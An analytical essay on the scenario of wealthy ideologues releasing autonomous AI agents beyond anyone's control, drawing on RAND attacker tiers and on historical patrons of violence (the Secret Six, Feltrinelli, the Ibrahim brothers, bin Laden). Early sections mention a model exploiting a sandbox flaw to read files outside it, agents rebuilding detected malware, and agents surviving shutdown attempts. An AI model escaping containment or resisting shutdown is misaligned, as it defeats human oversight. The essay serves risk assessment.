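# Wealthy ideologues and the deliberate release of AI agents nobody controls

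## The scenario and its five conditions

Some accounts of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) include a hypothetical case in which a rich person with extreme beliefs pays for an AI system that can act by itself, then releases it so that nobody, not even that person, can call it back. The system would keep running even if its sponsor were arrested or had a change of heart. It might break down within a day and achieve nothing, or it might do harm for as long as it runs.

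The rich stand out in this scenario because someone who owns the money outright needs nobody's approval to spend it. A company director answers to a board, a militant leader to donors and followers, and an intelligence chief to whoever sets the budget, any of whom can refuse. Wealthy people can also keep a project going for years without results and hire others for the skills they lack.

### Terms

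A *wealthy ideologue* is someone who can spend millions of dollars of their own money without anyone's approval and acts on an extreme ideology. An *extreme ideology* is a set of beliefs, of any political leaning, that justifies mass harm or imposing something irreversible on people without their consent. Being wealthy, holding blunt political opinions or being enthusiastic about powerful AI does not make someone an extremist. A *patron* is someone who funds a cause while others do the work. Most wealthy ideologues in this scenario would be patrons, though a rich programmer could in principle do the work alone.

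An *autonomous agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and accounts, without a person approving each step. An example is a program that looks for customers for a shop, writes to them from its own email account, reads the replies and changes its approach. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an autonomous agent.

Such an agent runs on a large AI model, whose abilities sit in its weights, the numbers produced by training. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download and run, so its developer cannot recall it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of having a finished model process a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, at an estimated half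 a cent or less. A patron with $10 million could not have trained either model, but can download an open-weight one for free. RAND excluded public models from its study, reasoning that securing particular copies has no value once anyone can get one.

An *ungoverned release* means deploying an agent so that no person or organisation, including its sponsor, directs it or can reliably stop it. Two other situations look similar from outside.

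One is an agent that its owner still directs. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes an espionage operation that Anthropic linked to the Russian state. The operation's agents checked whether security products had detected their malware and rebuilt it if so. The agents had a lot of autonomy, but people steered the operation and adjusted the agents' instructions. Anthropic could disrupt the operation because it relied on a model that Anthropic hosts.

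The other is an accidental escape, in which an agent gets past its limits without its owner wanting it to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a minor example, in which an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. After an accident, investigators can expect help from the owner, who usually wants the agent back and knows how it works, whereas after an ungoverned release they would face a sponsor who had spent money to make recall impossible.

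In *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine* (2016), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted the causes of dangerous AI into deliberate acts, engineering mistakes and effects of the surroundings. He considered deliberate acts the most dangerous, because a system built to do harm can also contain every ordinary mistake. An ungoverned release fits that argument especially well, because the patron chooses to release the agent but cannot control what it does a month later, and the outcome may be one the patron never wanted.

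### Where private wealth sits among attackers

Security analysts rank attackers by resources so that defenders can decide which ones to try to keep out. RAND's study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, divides attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) uses the same definitions and extends the work from model weights to research know-how.

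| Category | People | Time | Budget for one operation | What else the attacker has | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place beforehand | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations; also insiders, who have less money but better access |
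| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access that took decades to develop | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

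Matching a person's whole fortune to the OC budgets places them too high, because each budget is for a single operation. A person with $10 million would reach the ceiling of OC4, and a person with $1 billion the ceiling of OC5, only by spending everything they own on one attempt. Ten million dollars spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 a head, which has to cover equipment as well as pay. If the person with $10 million risks a tenth of it, they have $1 million, which puts them in OC3, with about ten professionals for some months.

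The billionaire is harder to place. One percent of the fortune equals an OC4 budget, and the billionaire could easily pay a hundred salaries. But the billionaire cannot buy the legal cover and access to communications networks that come with being a state, which make up the rest of the OC4 definition. Each RAND category includes all the capacities of those below it, so a strict reading keeps any private person below OC4, however much they spend. But RAND also treats the categories as thresholds along a continuum and invites readers to look for the best fit, which for a billionaire is somewhere between OC3 and OC4. States also have a price advantage because they reuse tools and access they paid for years ago, while a newcomer pays the whole cost of the first attempt.

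The scale fits the scenario only partly, because RAND designed it to measure how well an attacker could steal a model from a company, and a patron who uses an open-weight model does not need to steal one. It is still useful for estimating how many skilled people a given sum can keep at work, and for how long, though its 2024 headcounts may already be too high. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between well-resourced state operations and individuals. In one of its cases, an activist hacker with stolen access keys kept up a campaign against several victims that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. A rich person can now do more with a small staff, but so can someone who is not rich, so wealth makes less difference. People also chose the targets in these break-ins, so the cases are weak evidence about agents that run with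 nobody directing them.

A *high-resource threat actor* is a possible attacker with the money, staff and time of a sizeable organisation, but less than those of a leading state. AI developers have begun to plan for attackers close to that description. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI that would let a "well-resourced team" develop new chemical or biological weapons. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities, and Anthropic says it has realistic attackers in mind. For models past that threshold, Anthropic recommends security roughly at the level RAND designed to stop OC4. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in a system card that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced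 threat actors".

A rich individual could afford to spend a few million dollars and hire some recent graduates. In July 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column about what AI executives fear most, named "a well-resourced individual" alongside state-sponsored actors as someone who might use AI to make a pathogen. Ten years earlier, Yampolskiy's list of nine kinds of likely makers of malicious AI included militaries, criminals and doomsday cults, but not rich individuals. The recent texts show that people in the field take well-funded private attackers seriously, but these texts are about weapons and don't establish whether such a person would want an agent without an owner.

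### The five conditions

For the scenario to happen, five things have to come true in the same project:

1. A rich person holds a belief that favours such a release. Hatred of a government is not enough, and nor is a wish for power, because an agent that obeys would serve either purpose better.
2. That person spends money on it.
3. The money obtains the skill to build the agent.
4. The patron gives up control, at the moment when the project has finally produced something worth controlling.
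5. The agent survives without support. It has to be a *viable agent*, one that can keep itself running after release, paying its costs and surviving faults and attempts to shut it down.

If any one of these five conditions fails, there is no ungoverned release, though there may still be a danger. For example, if the patron keeps control, the agent still obeys an extremist. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic similarly broke the threat of new chemical and biological weapons into a well-resourced attempt, successful development, and use. It judged each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

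Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each is the probability *given that the earlier steps have happened*. The conditions here are probably linked. A belief strong enough to make someone spend millions on an agent without an owner may also make giving up control attractive, and treating the two as unrelated would then make the estimate too low.

Whether a patron can buy the necessary skill depends heavily on *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people gain by practising and working with others and can't get from written instructions alone. For example, a learner in a manual car may be told to let the clutch up slowly until the engine starts to pull, but still stalls repeatedly before getting it right, and then cannot explain what changed. A patron can buy written instructions for almost anything in an afternoon, but to get the practised skill, they must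 recruit people who already have it or wait for new people to acquire it.

How much protection this gives is in dispute, and most of the evidence comes from weapons research. Anthropic calls scarce human expertise the primary barrier to new chemical and biological weapons, and puts the number of world-leading specialists in the hundreds. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could not yet replace them, partly because it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. An exercise in the same system card points the other way. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imagined crop disease. Two teams had an expert in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and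 the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. However, the sample was tiny, and the teams only wrote plans, while a lack of tacit skill would show in laboratory work. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

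Building an AI agent is software work, which may have a lower barrier than laboratory work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that critical AI know-how is held in the minds of researchers and other staff, but that many of the most valuable ideas are compact enough to pass on in a short conversation. A failed experiment often takes minutes in software and can take weeks in biology, so a hired team can practise faster. These points don't show whether an ordinary team could build an agent that survives unaided.

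The *principal–agent problem* is the difficulty of getting hired people to do what their employer wants. (The "agent" in this term is the hired person, not an AI.) A car owner who knows nothing about engines cannot tell whether a rattle means a loose bolt or a worn-out exhaust, and pays for whichever repair the mechanic recommends. Car owners cope by asking for a second opinion, reading reviews or, at worst, going to court. A patron with a secret and probably illegal project has almost none of these remedies. The staff can pad their hours, deliver something that only looks finished, or go to the police. Experts whom RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk to AI companies, and a secret project with paid staff has insiders too. The patron also cannot fully test whether an AI agent can run without support except by releasing it, and then it cannot be taken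 back for repair. Hiring fellow believers would bring the staff's aims closer to the patron's, but it would leave far fewer engineers to choose from.

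## Rich backers of political violence: the Secret Six, Feltrinelli and the Ibrahim brothers

No wealthy ideologue is known to have paid for the release of AI agents nobody controls, so the nearest evidence comes from rich people who paid for violence by other people. Six Americans financed the abolitionist John Brown before his 1859 raid on Harpers Ferry, Virginia. The Italian publisher Giangiacomo Feltrinelli financed and led an armed group until his death in 1972. Two brothers from a wealthy Sri Lankan family, Inshaf and Ilham Ibrahim, were among the suicide bombers of Easter 2019. The causes had nothing in common, and how the patronage worked is a separate question from whether any of them was just.

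### The Secret Six

John Brown came to Boston in January 1857 to raise money. He had spent much of the previous year fighting pro-slavery settlers in the Kansas Territory, where his men killed five in one night. Franklin Sanborn, a young schoolteacher and secretary of the Massachusetts State Kansas Committee, took up his cause and introduced him to other Bostonians, according to the West Virginia Division of Culture and History. George Luther Stearns, a manufacturer, chaired the committee, and the physician Samuel Gridley Howe sat on it. Two ministers, Thomas Wentworth Higginson and Theodore Parker, also became backers. The sixth backer, Gerrit Smith, lived in New York State and had known Brown for about ten years.

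Writers invented the name "Secret Six" long after Brown's death. Only two of the six, Smith and Stearns, had fortunes, though Digital History's *John Brown and the Secret Six* describes them all as wealthy. Smith had inherited a great deal of land. The other four contributed introductions, their reputations and money raised from others.

The payments were small for men like Smith and Stearns. In a February 1858 letter reproduced on Civil War Notebook, a website of documents from the period, Stearns told Brown that he had arranged for him to receive $500 because he thought Brown needed it. Smith sent $200 in June 1859. Sanborn later estimated that a little over $4,000 in cash went into the Virginia plan, along with weapons worth perhaps twice as much. In today's prices the cash comes to roughly $150,000 and the whole to less than half a million dollars, below the $1 million that RAND allows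 for one operation by a major criminal group. The weapons included rifles that the Kansas committee had bought for settlers and revolvers that Stearns paid for himself.

Brown made the plan without his backers. In February 1858 he told Smith and Sanborn at Smith's house that he would enter Virginia with a small band, arm enslaved people and hold out in the mountains. By Sanborn's later account, his listeners raised objections for hours and Brown had an answer to each. Smith concluded that their friend had made up his mind and that they could not leave him to die alone. The two patrons could decide whether to fund the plan but had almost no say in its contents.

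Brown had a principal–agent problem of his own. He knew little about drilling soldiers, so in 1857 he hired Hugh Forbes, an Englishman who had fought under Garibaldi in Italy, for $100 a month. They quarrelled over strategy and money, and Forbes left. He then sent abusive letters to Sanborn and to Senator Charles Sumner. In February 1858, Stearns wrote to Brown that Forbes was claiming Brown had made a firm contract to pay him, based on promises from "the New England men", and asked whether this was true (Civil War Notebook, 2018). Stearns, one of the two richest backers, evidently did not know what Brown had promised on the strength of their support.

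That spring Forbes went to Washington and told several politicians about the plan. One of them, Senator Henry Wilson of Massachusetts, wrote to Howe in May and urged the backers to get the weapons out of Brown's hands. Stearns, as chairman of the Kansas committee, instructed Brown to use the rifles only in Kansas. The backers then met and postponed the Virginia plan over Higginson's objection. They gave Brown $500 to return to Kansas, where his presence would make Forbes's story look false, and promised him more later. Brown disliked the delay but needed the money, so he went. The raid took place 17 months after Forbes's leak.

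The backers could therefore still hold Brown back in May 1858, but over the following weeks they made this harder. The Kansas committee owed Stearns money, so it gave him ownership of the weapons as repayment, and he left them with Brown. The committee was then no longer answerable for what Brown did with them. The backers also asked Brown not to tell them the details of his plans. Smith wrote to Sanborn in July that he did not wish to know Brown's plans and hoped Brown would keep them to himself.

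The Secret Six were only partly ignorant of John Brown's movements. Civil War Notebook's *Gerrit Smith to John Brown, June 4, 1859* (2017) includes a note that at any given time one member might not know where Brown was, but another was sure to. A member who did not know could say so under questioning without lying. In the letter itself, Smith wrote warmly of Brown's "Kansas work", although Brown had left Kansas months before. An unsigned letter on the same website, apparently by Brown, similarly advised its recipient that he could tell Forbes "with perfect truth" that he did not know what had become of the writer.

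Brown and 21 followers seized the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry on October 16, 1859, and United States Marines recaptured it on the 18th. Virginia hanged Brown and six of his men. Despite the care taken over who knew what, Brown had left a bag of letters at the farmhouse he had rented nearby, and the authorities found the names of several backers in it.

The backers reacted differently. Smith destroyed his letters about the raid and denied knowing anything about it, then took refuge in an asylum, where he claimed to have only foggy memories of Brown, according to the New England Historical Society's *Samuel Gridley Howe, John Brown and the Secret Six*. Stearns also destroyed papers and fled to Canada, but came back to answer questions. Howe published a denial and went to Canada too. Sanborn fled, returned, and escaped arrest by federal marshals with his neighbours' help. Higginson stayed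 at home and openly defended Brown. Parker, who was dying in Italy, also defended him openly. A Senate committee questioned Howe and Stearns in 1860, but no court tried any of the six.

The backers gave Brown weapons they could not get back, and arranged to know less about how he would use them in order to protect themselves from prosecution. This looks partly like a deliberate surrender of control, but nothing suggests that they wanted him to be unstoppable, and most of them do not seem to have expected an attack on a federal armoury. They kept paying him in instalments, which left them a way of stopping him, and between them they could usually reach him. They also trusted his judgement, having spent hours with him and watched his conduct for two years. A patron who releases an AI agent that he cannot recall would have none of these advantages. The more limited lesson for AI is that patrons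 may loosen their hold on a project because close supervision would be dangerous to them. Smith's behaviour after the raid is also a reason not to take a backer's enthusiasm as a sign that he has accepted the consequences.

### Giangiacomo Feltrinelli

Feltrinelli paid for an armed group and also joined it. He was born in 1926 into one of the richest families in Italy, with money from timber, banking and property. He joined the Italian Communist Party as a young man, built a large library on the history of the labour movement and founded a publishing house in Milan in the mid-1950s. In 1957 he used his own money to publish Boris Pasternak's novel *Doctor Zhivago*, although both the Soviet authorities and his own party told him to stop.

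In the 1960s Feltrinelli visited Cuba, met Fidel Castro and came to believe that guerrilla methods could work in Europe. He also expected a right-wing coup in Italy. In December 1969 a bomb killed 17 people at a bank in Piazza Fontana in Milan. Police at first blamed anarchists, though courts later attributed the attack to neo-fascists. Feltrinelli went into hiding, and in 1970 he set up the Gruppi di Azione Partigiana (GAP), named after the city partisans of the Second World War. The group carried out bombings and arson attacks and interrupted television audio with short broadcasts of its own.

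There is no reliable total for what he spent. His money paid for safe houses, weapons, vehicles, travel and the living costs of people in hiding. It also meant the group did not have to rob banks, which was how several other armed groups of the period supported themselves and how some of their members ended up in prison. Publishing had also given him contacts in Cuba, Germany and Latin America that an ordinary militant would have needed years to make.

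In April 1971 a woman shot dead the Bolivian consul in Hamburg, a former police official who had taken part in the campaign against Che Guevara's guerrillas. The pistol left at the scene was one that Feltrinelli had bought in Italy. It is unclear how she got it and whether he knew what she would do with it. Inside the GAP, though, he kept more control than the Secret Six ever had over Brown. He founded, funded and commanded the group, and had no superior or equal there who could tell him that he was unsuited to the work.

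Feltrinelli died on the night of March 14, 1972, at Segrate, just outside Milan, when explosives went off at the foot of a high-voltage pylon. Police found his body the next day with false identity papers and took some time to identify him. Many on the Italian left believed the secret services had murdered him. In 1979, however, members of the Red Brigades, the best-known Italian armed group of the period, told a Milan court that he had died in action because of a technical mistake. The usual account today is that he and his companions were trying to cut the power to Milan and the charge exploded too early.

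On that account, he died because he lacked practised skill and had no good way to buy it. He could have paid a specialist in sabotage, but one who would work for an amateur in hiding is hard to find and harder to check. He could also have sent other people to the pylon, but he apparently thought that a revolutionary should take the same risks as his comrades.

Feltrinelli also failed to build an organisation that could carry on without him, despite his fortune. The GAP fell apart soon after his death, and some of its members joined the Red Brigades. With no millionaire behind them, the Red Brigades lived on robberies and ransoms, including roughly 1.5 billion lire for the shipowner Piero Costa in 1977, and stayed active into the 1980s. They had more members than the GAP and had learned to raise money and replace losses, which the GAP had little need to learn because its founder was rich.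 Feltrinelli's publishing house, which had staff and managers who knew their jobs, is still in business.

A released AI agent can look independent for a long time while a patron pays its bills, even though its ability to survive without the patron has never been tested. If the patron dies or the police freeze the accounts, the agent has to find its own money for the first time, probably while someone is looking for it.

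### Inshaf and Ilham Ibrahim

On April 21, 2019, suicide bombers attacked three churches and three luxury hotels in Sri Lanka during Easter services and breakfasts. ABC News' *Sri Lankan court finds 15 guilty for their roles* (2026) puts the death toll at 267, and Arab News' *Sri Lanka to issue verdict in landmark Easter attack trial* puts it at 279. Some counts include the bombers. Inshaf Ibrahim blew himself up at the Cinnamon Grand hotel. His younger brother Ilham, 31, attacked the Shangri-La with Zahran Hashim, the preacher who led the group. Their father, one of the richest spice traders in the country, had set Inshaf up with a copper factory.

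The most specific figure for the brothers' spending comes from a police inspector, Ravindra Wimalasiri. He told the Presidential Commission of Inquiry into the attacks that Inshaf had spent about 45 million rupees, or $240,000, between January and April 2019 on the operations of National Thowheed Jamaath, Zahran's group. Inshaf owned several companies and kept no records of the spending, according to *One suicide bomber went on spending spree before Sri Lanka Easter attacks*. The sum is therefore approximate, and it is testimony, not a finding by the Commission. The case is still a good example of an owner spending money that nobody else had to approve.

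Sri Lanka Brief reported that another investigator told the Commission the attackers had used 41 bank accounts, all Sri Lankan, and that the money had been raised within the country. Some investigators thought the brothers might have financed the whole plot. In September 2019 police were trying to freeze about $33 million of suspects' assets. Inshaf's reported spending was less than one percent of that, so money probably did not limit the attackers.

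The Commission itself examined purchases of scrap metal from state corporations by Colossus, one of Inshaf's companies. According to Faizer Shaheid, a legal researcher who summarised the Commission's report for the Sri Lankan press, it found no breach of the guidelines for these sales but recommended a further inquiry into possible bribery. The Commission also concluded that an academic living abroad had helped to fund a student movement from which some of Zahran's associates came. Qatar had detained the academic for five months and released him without charge, and he threatened to sue the Sri Lankan government for defamation.

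Money helped the group get premises and supplies, and the brothers' standing as businessmen probably protected them from suspicion. Investigators believe the two brothers, Zahran and a software engineer leased a coconut estate as a training camp. Police raided it in January 2019 and found around 100 kilograms of explosives. Police did not connect the explosives to the brothers in time, and the group attacked three months later. The spending Wimalasiri described falls in those three months, so the group may have been replacing what it had lost, though his evidence does not establish that.

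The brothers supplied little of the technical skill. United Nations monitors believed that the group's explosives specialists had studied Islamic State methods online, according to Outlook India's *Sri Lanka's 2019 Easter Bombings* (2026). Zahran's brother Rilwan lost several fingers and injured an eye in an accident in 2018, but the group carried on experimenting and succeeded. Feltrinelli's accident ended his group because he led and funded it, whereas Rilwan's only delayed the Sri Lankan group. The comparison gives some support to Brent and McKelvey's argument that safety assessments overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. However, each of the group's bombs only had to work once, and even so one failed at its intended target.

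The brothers did not lead the attacks either. The Sunday Times' *Easter attack mastermind claims Govt contradicts FBI and Australian police findings* quotes an affidavit by the American Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that names Zahran as the mastermind. Wimalasiri told the Commission that Ilham's wife, Fatima Jiffry, had drawn both brothers into extremism. She killed herself, her children and three police officers when police came to the family's house on the day of the attacks. If Wimalasiri was right, the brothers became extremists through their family and then found Zahran, a preacher who already had followers and a plan.

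Inshaf left four voice recordings explaining why he had become a suicide bomber and how his wife should manage his properties. He also left a message for his workers, and he had booked tickets to Malaysia so that his family could escape the consequences. So he still cared about what would happen after his death, but he went ahead with something he would be unable to correct.

It is still disputed who else may have funded or protected the group. In 2019 Azath Salley, a Muslim politician who had just resigned as a provincial governor, told a parliamentary inquiry that state intelligence services had funded the extremists (Dawn, *Easter bombers on Sri Lanka payroll*, 2019). A 2023 documentary by Britain's Channel 4 relied on Azad Maulana, a former aide to a Sri Lankan politician, who alleged that Suresh Sallay, a former head of military intelligence, had met members of the group in February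 2018 and told them that an unsafe country would help the Rajapaksa family return to power. A government committee largely dismissed the claim because Suresh Sallay had been posted abroad at the time. Colombo Telegraph (2026) dates his posting in Malaysia from November 2016 to December 2018. *Easter Sunday attacks investigation* (Buwaneka Perera, 2026) reports that a church research centre criticised the committee for having no power to compel witnesses and for relying mainly on denials by the accused.

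The authorities have since reopened the matter. In April 2025 the president had the Commission's full report sent to criminal investigators, according to *Presidential Commission Report on Easter Sunday Attacks handed over to CID* (Sri Lanka President's Office, 2025). Police arrested Sallay on February 25, 2026, and he was still under a detention order in October, according to Onlanka's *Suresh Sallay to return to CID custody after hospital discharge* (2026). Melani Manel Perera's *Sallay masterminded Easter 2019 massacres* reports prosecutors' claim that he used military intelligence funds to pay the legal costs of freeing one of Zahran's associates after a clash in 2017. In June the public security minister told parliament that there was credible evidence of a conspiracy. The minister said four men had allegedly gathered information on churches under Sallay's direction three weeks before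 the bombings, according to Zulfick Farzan's *'Credible Evidence' Links Salley To Easter Plot* (2026). Prosecutors have also alleged that officials hid an informant's file on Zahran with Sallay's knowledge, and the court listed the case for January 27, 2027, according to Lanka Newspapers' *Easter Sunday Attacks Probe* (2026). Sallay denies the accusations, and no court has ruled on them.

A separate trial ended on September 22, 2026, when a court in Colombo convicted 15 men of helping to organise the bombings and acquitted nine. The convicted men received sentences of at least 200 years each. The verdict did not resolve the allegations against the intelligence services. The UN monitors concluded that Islamic State's leaders neither directed the attacks nor knew of them in advance, whereas the FBI affidavit records Zahran's claim that they had approved his group as an affiliate. Both could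 be true, since approving an affiliate does not require knowing its plans.

The allegations against Sallay would change the picture of who was behind the group, but the only payment described in detail was for legal costs two years before the attacks, and it would not replace the money that Inshaf reportedly spent in 2019. Supporters of the Rajapaksa family reject any state involvement in the bombings. Some of them say instead, as Arab News also reported, that the militants had been intelligence assets who double-crossed their handlers and acted on their own. If so, a paymaster who wanted to keep control would have lost it anyway. This account is unproven and concerns human agents, but a patron who meant to keep some control over an AI agent after releasing it could lose that control in the same way.

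### Payers at a distance and payers who took part

Smith and Stearns funded violence from a distance, while Feltrinelli and the Ibrahim brothers took part in it and died doing so. John Brown's raid also had a patron who took part. Francis Jackson Meriam, a young abolitionist with an inheritance, arrived the day before with $600 in gold and asked to join. He guarded supplies during the raid and escaped. Osama bin Laden both led al-Qaeda and helped fund it, though little of its money was his own.

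Backers who kept their distance were safer but had less control. Smith and Stearns survived and kept their fortunes, but they learned of Brown's promises from other people's complaints and could not stop him from keeping their letters. Feltrinelli took part himself, which gave him as much control as anyone could have over a secret group, but he was still incompetent. The Ibrahim brothers gave up the safety of distance to take part in the attack, though they did not command it.

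For an ungoverned release, the attitude of patrons who took part in the violence themselves is more worrying than that of distant patrons like Smith and Stearns. Distant patrons have lives to go back to, so they have a reason to want a way of stopping things, whereas patrons who expect to die have much less use for control afterwards. The Ibrahim brothers knowingly chose an irreversible act, which can't be said of the Secret Six. But they also knew roughly what would happen and when it would be over. Someone who released a lasting AI agent would be accepting consequences with no fixed end, and might not live to see whether they served the cause. Willingness to die in a planned attack is only weak evidence of willingness to accept such consequences.

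The secret got out in all three cases. Forbes told senators about Brown's plan, and in August 1859 someone warned the Secretary of War in an anonymous letter, which he ignored. On April 4, 2019, Sri Lanka's intelligence service received a warning that named Zahran and identified churches as possible targets. In July 2026 a court sentenced a former police chief and a former senior defence official to death for failing to act on the warnings, although Sri Lanka has executed nobody since 1976. Each extra person who knows of a plan makes a leak more likely, but a leak stops the plan only if someone in authority believes it and acts.

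These cases are also a poor sample of rich people who have paid for violence. They are on record because something exploded or people died, while groups that took a patron's money and did nothing with it have mostly left no trace. That makes patrons look more effective than they are. The record could also make patrons look clumsier than they are, because it would omit any who paid in cash, stayed away and were never suspected. Patrons who take part are easier to identify. Investigators in Sri Lanka could name the bombers from DNA, while the evidence against Smith and Stearns consisted largely of letters that both men tried to burn. Much of what historians know about the Secret Six comes from Sanborn and Higginson, who wrote about it freely in later life, when many Northerners regarded Brown as a hero. Backers of a cause that ended in disgrace would have had good reason to keep quiet.

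For these reasons the cases can show that a kind of behaviour occurs, but not how often. None of the patrons deliberately gave up the ability to call off a project, which is some evidence that people who would do so are rare. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because until recently a patron had few ways to give up that control. The people he paid could always change their minds, ask for more money or talk to the police.

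## Osama bin Laden and how little of al-Qaeda's money was his own

Osama bin Laden, the standard example of a millionaire terrorist, came from one of the richest families in Saudi Arabia and led al-Qaeda, the group that carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001 (9/11) in the United States. By 2001, other people were paying for nearly everything al-Qaeda did. Bin Laden never had the use of anything like the $300 million or so that American officials believed for years he had inherited and was spending to run the group.

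Much of what the public knows about al-Qaeda's finances comes from *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, which Roth, Greenburg and Wille wrote as staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry. They read classified intelligence and interviewed officials of every rank. The commissioners saw drafts but did not approve the final text. The staff started from 1998, so they looked less closely at bin Laden's earlier years, and some of their evidence came from prisoners, who may have lied.

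*Al Qaeda's Means and Methods to Raise, Move, and Use Money*, a chapter of that 9/11 Commission study, reports that bin Laden received about $1 million a year from around 1970 until 1993 or 1994, or some $24 million in all. It also cites a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimate that al-Qaeda cost about $30 million a year to run before 9/11, more than bin Laden received in that whole period. Donations covered almost all of that cost.

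### How the $300 million figure arose

The figure probably began as a rumour among Saudi businessmen. In November 1998 an American intelligence report called it a "reasonable estimate" of bin Laden's wealth a few years earlier. Analysts had added up his investments in Sudan and his likely share of the family's construction company. They also argued that the fortune must still be intact because he could not otherwise have set up al-Qaeda so quickly in Afghanistan, but they did not consider that the money might have come from someone else.

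American officials corrected the mistake by asking the Saudis. After Vice President Al Gore raised the matter with Crown Prince Abdullah in 1999, American officials made two trips to Saudi Arabia and later interviewed members of the bin Laden family. The officials learned that in 1994 the Saudi government had made the family sell Osama's share of the company and had frozen the proceeds. 9/11 Commission staff accepted that the share would otherwise have given him about $300 million. The analysts had therefore valued the share about right but had not found out whether he could spend the money.

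The old figure stayed in use after it was corrected. Fox News reported that Kenneth Katzman, a terrorism specialist at the Congressional Research Service, repeated it in a report that drew on a 1996 State Department fact sheet. By February 2002 he had widened his estimate to between $50 million and $300 million and added that al-Qaeda now seemed to support itself, but few people noticed. Bin Laden's estranged sister-in-law, Carmen Binladin, said she did not believe the whole family had cut him off. Gifts from relatives are hard to rule out, but they would have had to be enormous to cover much of $30 million a year.

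A wealthy ideologue's net worth is a poor guide to what they can spend once a government acts against them, especially if the wealth is a share in a company that relatives run.

### What his wealth did provide

Bin Laden's background gave him standing and contacts. While fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan in the 1980s, he got to know wealthy Saudis who could later help him. The US Treasury office that freezes foreign assets wrote in a memo that his family's name had led people to trust him to receive and distribute charitable money. He could then direct it to local institutions in many countries and recruit there. The officials thought the exaggerated estimates of his fortune made al-Qaeda look less dangerous than it was.

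His money also helped him establish himself in Sudan, where he lived from about 1992 to 1996, though how much is disputed. He was said to own 35 companies there. 9/11 Commission staff concluded that some had perhaps never been his, that others were small or unprofitable, and that he may have invested mainly to win influence with the Sudanese government. By contrast, Shapiro and Siegel, citing a book by the terrorism researcher Rohan Gunaratna, wrote in *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations* that the businesses earned enough to support thousands of followers and run training camps. The staff had better access to intelligence, but they studied this period least. Bin Laden's own money may have mattered more in the early 1990s than it did later.

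Either way, he lost the money when Sudan pressed him to leave in 1996 and apparently seized his companies and accounts. He reached Afghanistan with almost nothing and took months to recover by going back to the rich Saudis he had met in the 1980s. He turned out to be much better at raising money than at earning it. Al-Qaeda still had bin Laden after his fortune was gone, whereas Feltrinelli's group lost its patron himself and fell apart soon after.

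### Receipts and secrecy

Al-Qaeda was strict about spending the money it raised. Its finance chief, a trained accountant called Sheikh Qari Sa'id, reportedly refused to pay $1,500 for a trip to Saudi Arabia to get visas for the 9/11 attacks until bin Laden overruled him. Sa'id probably did not know the trip's purpose. The group was strict even before money ran short. *AFGP-2002-800573*, a file of papers from its work in Somalia and the Ogaden in 1993, when bin Laden was probably still receiving his allowance, lists spending on shoes and socks and includes signed statements from men who had received cash.

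Such paperwork can lead the police to a secret group. In his book *The terrorist's dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro explains why leaders accept this danger. They have a principal–agent problem too, since members may steal, quarrel over targets or use more violence than the leaders want. To keep members in line, leaders ask for reports, receipts and membership lists. If they stop asking, the group becomes harder to find, but the leaders no longer know what members are doing.

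Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, give three reasons for keeping records in spite of the risk:

- An attack can fail through bad luck or through laziness, and a leader can tell which only by comparing a member's results over time.
- Few people are willing to join, so leaders must discipline poor members without dismissing them, and that takes a memory of who did what.
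- Leaders themselves get killed or arrested, and their successors need to know what happened before.

They also read 90 memoirs by members of armed groups from the 1880s onwards. Fifty-seven described serious conflicts between what leaders and members wanted, and 25 mentioned record-keeping that put the group at risk. The second number may be too low, because authors tend to leave out dull details such as receipts.

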